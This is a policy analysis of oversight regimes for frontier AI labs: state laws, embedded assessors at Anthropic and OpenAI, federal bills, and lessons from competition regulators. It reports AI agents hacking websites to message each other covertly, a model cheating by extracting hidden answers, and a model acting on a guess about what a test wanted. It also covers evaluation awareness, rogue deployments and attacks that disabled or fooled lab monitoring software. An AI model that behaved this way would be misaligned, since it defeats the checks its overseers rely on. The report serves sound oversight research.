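American states have mostly tried to make developers disclose more. When the main state laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that legislators were focusing more on transparency and less on making companies liable for harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

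California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries give California some information about unreleased models that the EU may struggle to get.

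Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect a lab.

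New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will mainly collect and assess what companies disclose. The department has long experience of supervising banks and insurers, but the new office has no track record yet.

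Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count something as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or injury, but that they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board for each other. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks before it became public, according to a Reuters report quoted by Irwin. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so California might be entitled to a report of this only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

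California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### METR inside Anthropic

No public body is known to have staff working permanently inside an AI company, but several private organisations now do. These staff, called embedded assessors, are outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded assessors. In October the company announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

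Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Evaluators who work in the building can also come across things that nobody thought to mention and that an outside evaluator might not know to ask for.

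Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. The first major test of this rule came within three weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the report suggested that the effect was dramatic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

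METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An ordinary confidential audit might have produced nothing public. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree. A public body with access to the full evidence could check that judgment, but no American law gives any such body the right to see it.

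Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from a harsh report than a nonprofit does.

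METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It disclosed two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. But an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, and AI companies can use this as a reason to limit access.

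### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. He did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

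| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring systems, is planned |
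| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI has several ways to limit or delay what the public sees. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles the company published in September allowed time to fix problems before an assessor reports them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify if an assessor finds that the company's tests are poor.

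OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential to the deal.

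Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. It will also publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

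Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so someone with a serious concern might never raise it.

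OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed OpenAI had not met the pledge, but gave it credit for choosing capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

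### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals that would replace some of this voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The **FRONTIER Act** is the oldest of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would also have overridden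 new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

Trahan's revised version, released in November, sets a national minimum that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, but the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

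Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would turn the administration's unpublished arrangements into a statutory licensing system.

The **SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It is the only one of the three bills that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government's AI centre could also limit how fast a company's models gained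 new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until June 2028 even if Congress passed the bill this month.

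The bill would also require many more staff than the centre seems to have. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI to study one group of risks. At that rate, the government would need at least 30 evaluators to cover five companies, plus people to write the standards and review the results. The other two bills would require fewer government testers, but someone would still have to approve the verification organisations and judge their work.

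### How far up the ladder each body can go

The table compares the bodies by the same forms of access used to compare the powers of the FTC, the CMA and the Commission. "Voluntary" means the body can have this access only if the company agrees, and some companies may not have agreed.

| Body | Documents and answers | Bulk data | Explanations from engineers | Tests of the model | On-site access | Continuing access |
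|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| US centre (CAISSI) and NSA | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; up to 30 days' early access under the executive order | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory | Compulsory, if needed to check compliance | Written answers only; no power to compel interviews | Compulsory | No express power in Articles 91 to 93 | No express power in Articles 91 to 93 |
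| California's Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory reports | None | None | None | None | Compulsory, through regular risk summaries |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | Compulsory disclosures | None | None | None | None | Compulsory incident reports |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary, close to an employee's access | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement |
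| OpenAI's four assessors | Voluntary, within an agreed scope | Selected training data or test records | Approved staff, for some assessors | Selected models | Yes, by agreement | Fixed periods for Apollo and Transluce |

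## Which lessons from the agencies carry over to frontier AI audits?

The agencies' lessons about staff, access and money should be of some use to the bodies that examine frontier AI models. But these models differ from ranking systems in ways that affect how to investigate them.

### How a frontier model differs from a ranking system

Investigators of the shopping site know that its ranking system does one job, putting products in order, so they can test it by rerunning 10,000 real searches. Nobody could write a similar set of tests for a frontier model, and an examiner can test only a small sample of what it might do. AI companies use their models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if checking progress takes little effort. They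 do much worse at strategic judgement and stealth.

Even a small sample can be hard to score. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest was about 24 times the lowest, whereas the CMA's highest estimate of what cookies were worth to publishers, which also depended on the method, was only twice its lowest.

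Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. A shopping site can treat investigators differently only if someone has written software to spot them, but a frontier model may recognise a test without being designed to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, they would pick out the test about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

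Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots and found that recognising a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of dangerous tasks when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it didn't. The gap may exist partly because the most obviously dangerous tasks also look the most like tests. In another case, a model wrote that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

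Based on eight experiments with 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends keeping the tests but narrowing the claims. An examiner could report that a model refused dangerous requests under certain conditions, without claiming it will refuse them in use.

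Frontier AI models can also do harm before release, because AI companies put their most capable models to work internally first. A new ranking, by contrast, can't harm shoppers until the company shows it to some of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models used internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but a test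 of a finished model does come too late for anything that happens during development.

Finally, the agencies mostly investigate harm that has already happened and left a trace in the logs. The worst harms that people fear from frontier models have not happened, so an examiner has to estimate how likely they are from what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the company's safeguards would stop it. An investigator who found fewer suspicious results in a ranking would normally worry less, but a model that seems to misbehave less may have learned to avoid detection. METR took some reassurance from OpenAI's having caught and reported misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, and would worry about such evasion if a later model misbehaved much less.

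This last difference is already narrowing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over part of a German website, and an investigator could examine those incidents using logs, documents and interviews, much as the CMA does.

### A few experts placed early do more than a large separate team

Hunt thought the CMA got its best return from one or two technologists advising a case team. Some of the most useful work on AI companies has also needed very few people. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its AI agents, and could disable or fool it with modest effort. METR said the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, so a current model would find such attacks much harder. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI,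 in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found new weaknesses.

These exercises took three and six person-weeks. They don't prove that a larger team would have done worse, and Hunt never compared costs. A small team can show that a company's monitoring has a gap, but showing that there are no others takes far more work. METR also runs tests at very large scale with its own software, which engineers have to build and maintain. The lesson therefore carries over to finding problems, but an agency that has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release also needs a larger team.

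### Qualitative technical staff matter as much as coders

The CMA's technology insight advisers read documents and question engineers. An AI examiner may need people like them even more than the CMA does, because, as Apollo Research points out, many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. For example, someone has to find out whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of the model and what happens after an alert.

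METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows how useful these skills can be, since it found a weakness that an examiner who could only run tests might have missed. The report, from February 2026, assessed the risks of automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing.

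Nobody has measured whether these staff contribute as much as coders, at the CMA or anywhere else, and METR's reviewers may well be able to code too. But the lesson carries over, and it probably matters more for AI companies than for online shops, because much of the risk depends on how a company uses a model before the public sees it.

### The power to order a test is worth more than the power to request documents

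Before joining the CMA, Hunt worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, where evidence of this kind changed policy. Parliament had told the regulator to cap the price of payday loans, and many people feared that borrowers who could no longer get them would turn to loan sharks. Hunt's team studied past customers who had been only marginally profitable to lenders and found that they would most likely be much better off without the loans, which supported a tighter cap. In separate field experiments, the regulator learned that giving customers more information, a remedy it had been using, often had little or no effect.

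Hunt wrote of having changed opinion about markets more often because of detailed data and experiments than because of qualitative evidence. But this kind of work can be slow and expensive, and the results can be hard to explain to a judge.

The case for tests over documents is weaker with frontier models. A model may recognise a test or cheat on it, while an internal incident report may describe behaviour that no test would have produced. METR says that testing before release can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. For its report on the four companies, METR tested the models and read their raw reasoning, but it also relied on private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

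An examiner therefore needs both powers. The most valuable thing to order may be a test of the company's defences, like the attack on Anthropic's monitoring. It isn't clear that the EU could order such a test, since Article 92 of the AI Act is about evaluating models, and a company might argue that its monitoring software is not a model.

### Outside testing should justify inside access

The CMA's work on fake reviews followed this order. The agency scraped reviews from several platforms, looked for suspicious patterns, and used what it found to decide which companies to investigate in depth. It also learned how detection methods work so it could judge the ones the companies used. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other fields often begin with a complaint or a sign of risk, because regulators don't have the staff to inspect everyone.

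If outside tests of a model on sale show that users can easily get round a safeguard, an examiner can likewise ask for the company's own tests of that safeguard. But if only the company's staff use a model, outsiders can't test it. A regulator that had to find outside evidence first couldn't start an investigation during this period, which is the one METR and Apollo worry about most.

Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed had a way to get confidential information. Outside tests should therefore not be a condition for access in frontier AI audits, though they are still a good way to decide what to ask for. The right to ask could instead depend on how capable a model is, whether the company has started to use it internally, or whether there has been an incident, just as the Digital Services Act relies on a platform's number of users.

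### Voluntary access does not replace compulsion

The best evidence for this comes from METR, which has more experience with voluntary access than almost anyone. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information.

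The terms were better for the report on four companies, none of which had a right to approve it. But any of them could have left the project without the public finding out, and they could redact private information. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

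Supporters of voluntary access can point out that it has produced more public evidence about unreleased models than any legal power has. Governments can also influence companies without a law. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). When Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security weaknesses in software, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the company had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out" (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*).

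These arrangements work as long as the company wants to cooperate. Examiners most need access when a company has something to hide, which is also when it has the most reason to refuse. The lesson that examiners need legal power to compel access therefore carries over fully, although that power is not enough by itself. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a state may have formal authority over a system without the technical means to use it. The EU's AI Office has the authority but has not yet shown publicly that it has the technical means.

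### A unit without secure law and money can vanish within weeks

The CFPB lost most or all of its technologists within a month of the change of administration, and no law requires the American or British governments to have a body that tests frontier models. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a wider American effort to make agencies smaller and simpler. One executive order told seven government bodies to eliminate, as far as possible, whatever the law didn't require. A rule adopted in February 2026 also lets the government move some career officials into posts from which it can dismiss them at will. Government evaluators might be among them if officials decide that the evaluators' findings influence policy.

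Most of this evidence comes from one country under one administration, and the CFPB's staffing plan showed that a legal requirement may offer little protection. Private evaluators have different weaknesses. METR doesn't rely on Congress for its $71 million in commitments, but it does rely on donors, and companies can withdraw its access. The lesson applies to all of these evaluators, and a law creating a public one should specify its work, as should a law creating a technologist unit.

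### How many examiners would it take?

Suppose a government wants to examine every major model before release. If six developers each release five major models a year, and four examiners spend six weeks on each model, the work takes 6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 720 person-weeks a year. If each examiner works 44 weeks a year, the government needs about 16 examiners.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The assumed six weeks may be too generous, since METR received GPT-5 only four weeks before its release and the American executive order allows up to 30 days.

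| Change to the assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time examiners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 16 |
| Four weeks per release | 480 | 11 |
| Two major releases a year from each developer | 288 | 7 |
| Ten major releases a year from each developer | 1,440 | 33 |
| Two people also attack each developer's monitoring for three weeks, twice a year | 792 | 18 |
| Six people work at each developer all year, with no separate teams for releases | 1,584 | 36 |

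The number of releases is particularly uncertain because companies update their models often. In August 2026, some OpenAI customers were using a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while others still had the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The examiners would have to decide whether the August version counted as a major release.

Averages also hide busy periods. With 30 releases a year and a six-week examination for each, about 3.5 examinations would be under way on average. Ignoring holidays, 16 examiners could handle four at once. If releases came at random, more than four examinations would overlap about 27% of the time. The government would need 28 examiners to handle seven at once, which would be enough about 97% of the time. Releases probably cluster more than they would at random, because companies respond to one another.

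Thirty releases a year is also far more than METR has managed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on model evaluations in 2025 and two in 2026. Three of the 2025 evaluations were done without the developer's involvement. By 2026 METR was also assessing whole companies periodically, which it considers much more promising than examining single models at release. The row with six people at each developer is closest to that approach.

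None of these figures includes lawyers, security staff or researchers who develop new tests. Adding one of them for each examiner would raise the original 16 to about 33 people. At the roughly $305,000 per post that the CFPB budgeted, they would cost about $10 million a year, as much as Congress allowed the American centre in 2024. Computing would cost extra, and experienced AI researchers would probably expect higher pay. But Britain's institute already has more than 100 technical staff, so a government could afford a team of this size.

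### Are banks or aircraft a better model?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervision suits frontier AI better than the FTC's case-by-case enforcement in one important respect, because supervisors can ask questions without first suspecting wrongdoing. By June 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were discussing AI in every routine examination, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. They asked how banks limited what their systems could do, how people reviewed the results, and whether there was an emergency shutdown. So far the regulators have mostly been gathering facts, but they didn't need to open a new case against each bank to do so.

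Supervisors can also react quickly. After the Mythos model exposed weaknesses in banks' software, regulators suspended cybersecurity examinations so the banks could focus on repairs, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. The suspension may have been sensible, but it also reduced oversight at a dangerous time.

The comparison makes the current arrangements at AI companies look better than they are, because METR lacks the legal right of access that bank supervisors have. If Congress gave public examiners that right, they would still need the agencies' methods, such as asking for logs in a usable form and noticing when an engineer's answer is incomplete. Supervision and technologist units are therefore compatible, and the CFPB combined them when it sent technologists on its examinations.

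Aviation offers two precedents. Regulators certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and separate investigators study crashes. Certification works best when the design stays fixed and behaves the same way in tests as in service, but frontier models may do neither. Certification can also fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. American regulators had left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

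Crash investigation is easier to copy. The US National Transportation Safety Board has already analysed crashes of self-driving cars, as Raji and colleagues note. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions outside investigators of an AI incident should answer and the access they might need. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could use the agencies' techniques almost unchanged, but they would start only after the damage was done.

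### Should governments license private auditors instead?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. They want private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, to get secure access to confidential information and examine whole companies. They set out four levels of assurance. The first is the best that current audits achieve, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second requires more access and relies less on the company's word, and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

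Private organisations have done much of the best public work on frontier models, so this is a serious proposal. Some of its many contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the subject but also have a stake in it.

But private auditors also struggle to keep up with frontier models. METR could not get a reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would not have got one as a government department either. Governments can also share tools cheaply. Denmark's competition authority built software to detect cartels and made it available to agencies in Spain, Sweden and elsewhere, according to Hunt. At least one government unit uses METR's testing software.

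Licensing wouldn't remove the need for public experts either. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, so somebody in government would have to understand them. The record of company-paid audits in the EU suggests that somebody in government should also repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues recognise the conflict of interest when companies pay their auditors, and call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Private auditors could do most of the testing, but a small public team would still need enough skill to detect poor or biased audits.

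### Does close access invite capture?

Capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

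METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured organisation. It rejected the reasoning in part of Anthropic's risk report, and it reported a higher detected rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested in the same way. It accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic's October announcement that it could not veto METR's findings.

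The omissions METR admits to are more worrying. An evaluator can reach honest conclusions and still leave out a few awkward details to protect a relationship, and readers can't tell how many. A public examiner could be tempted to do the same, especially one who hopes to work for an AI company later. Rotating examiners between companies would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. A legal right of access would help more, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by ending the relationship.
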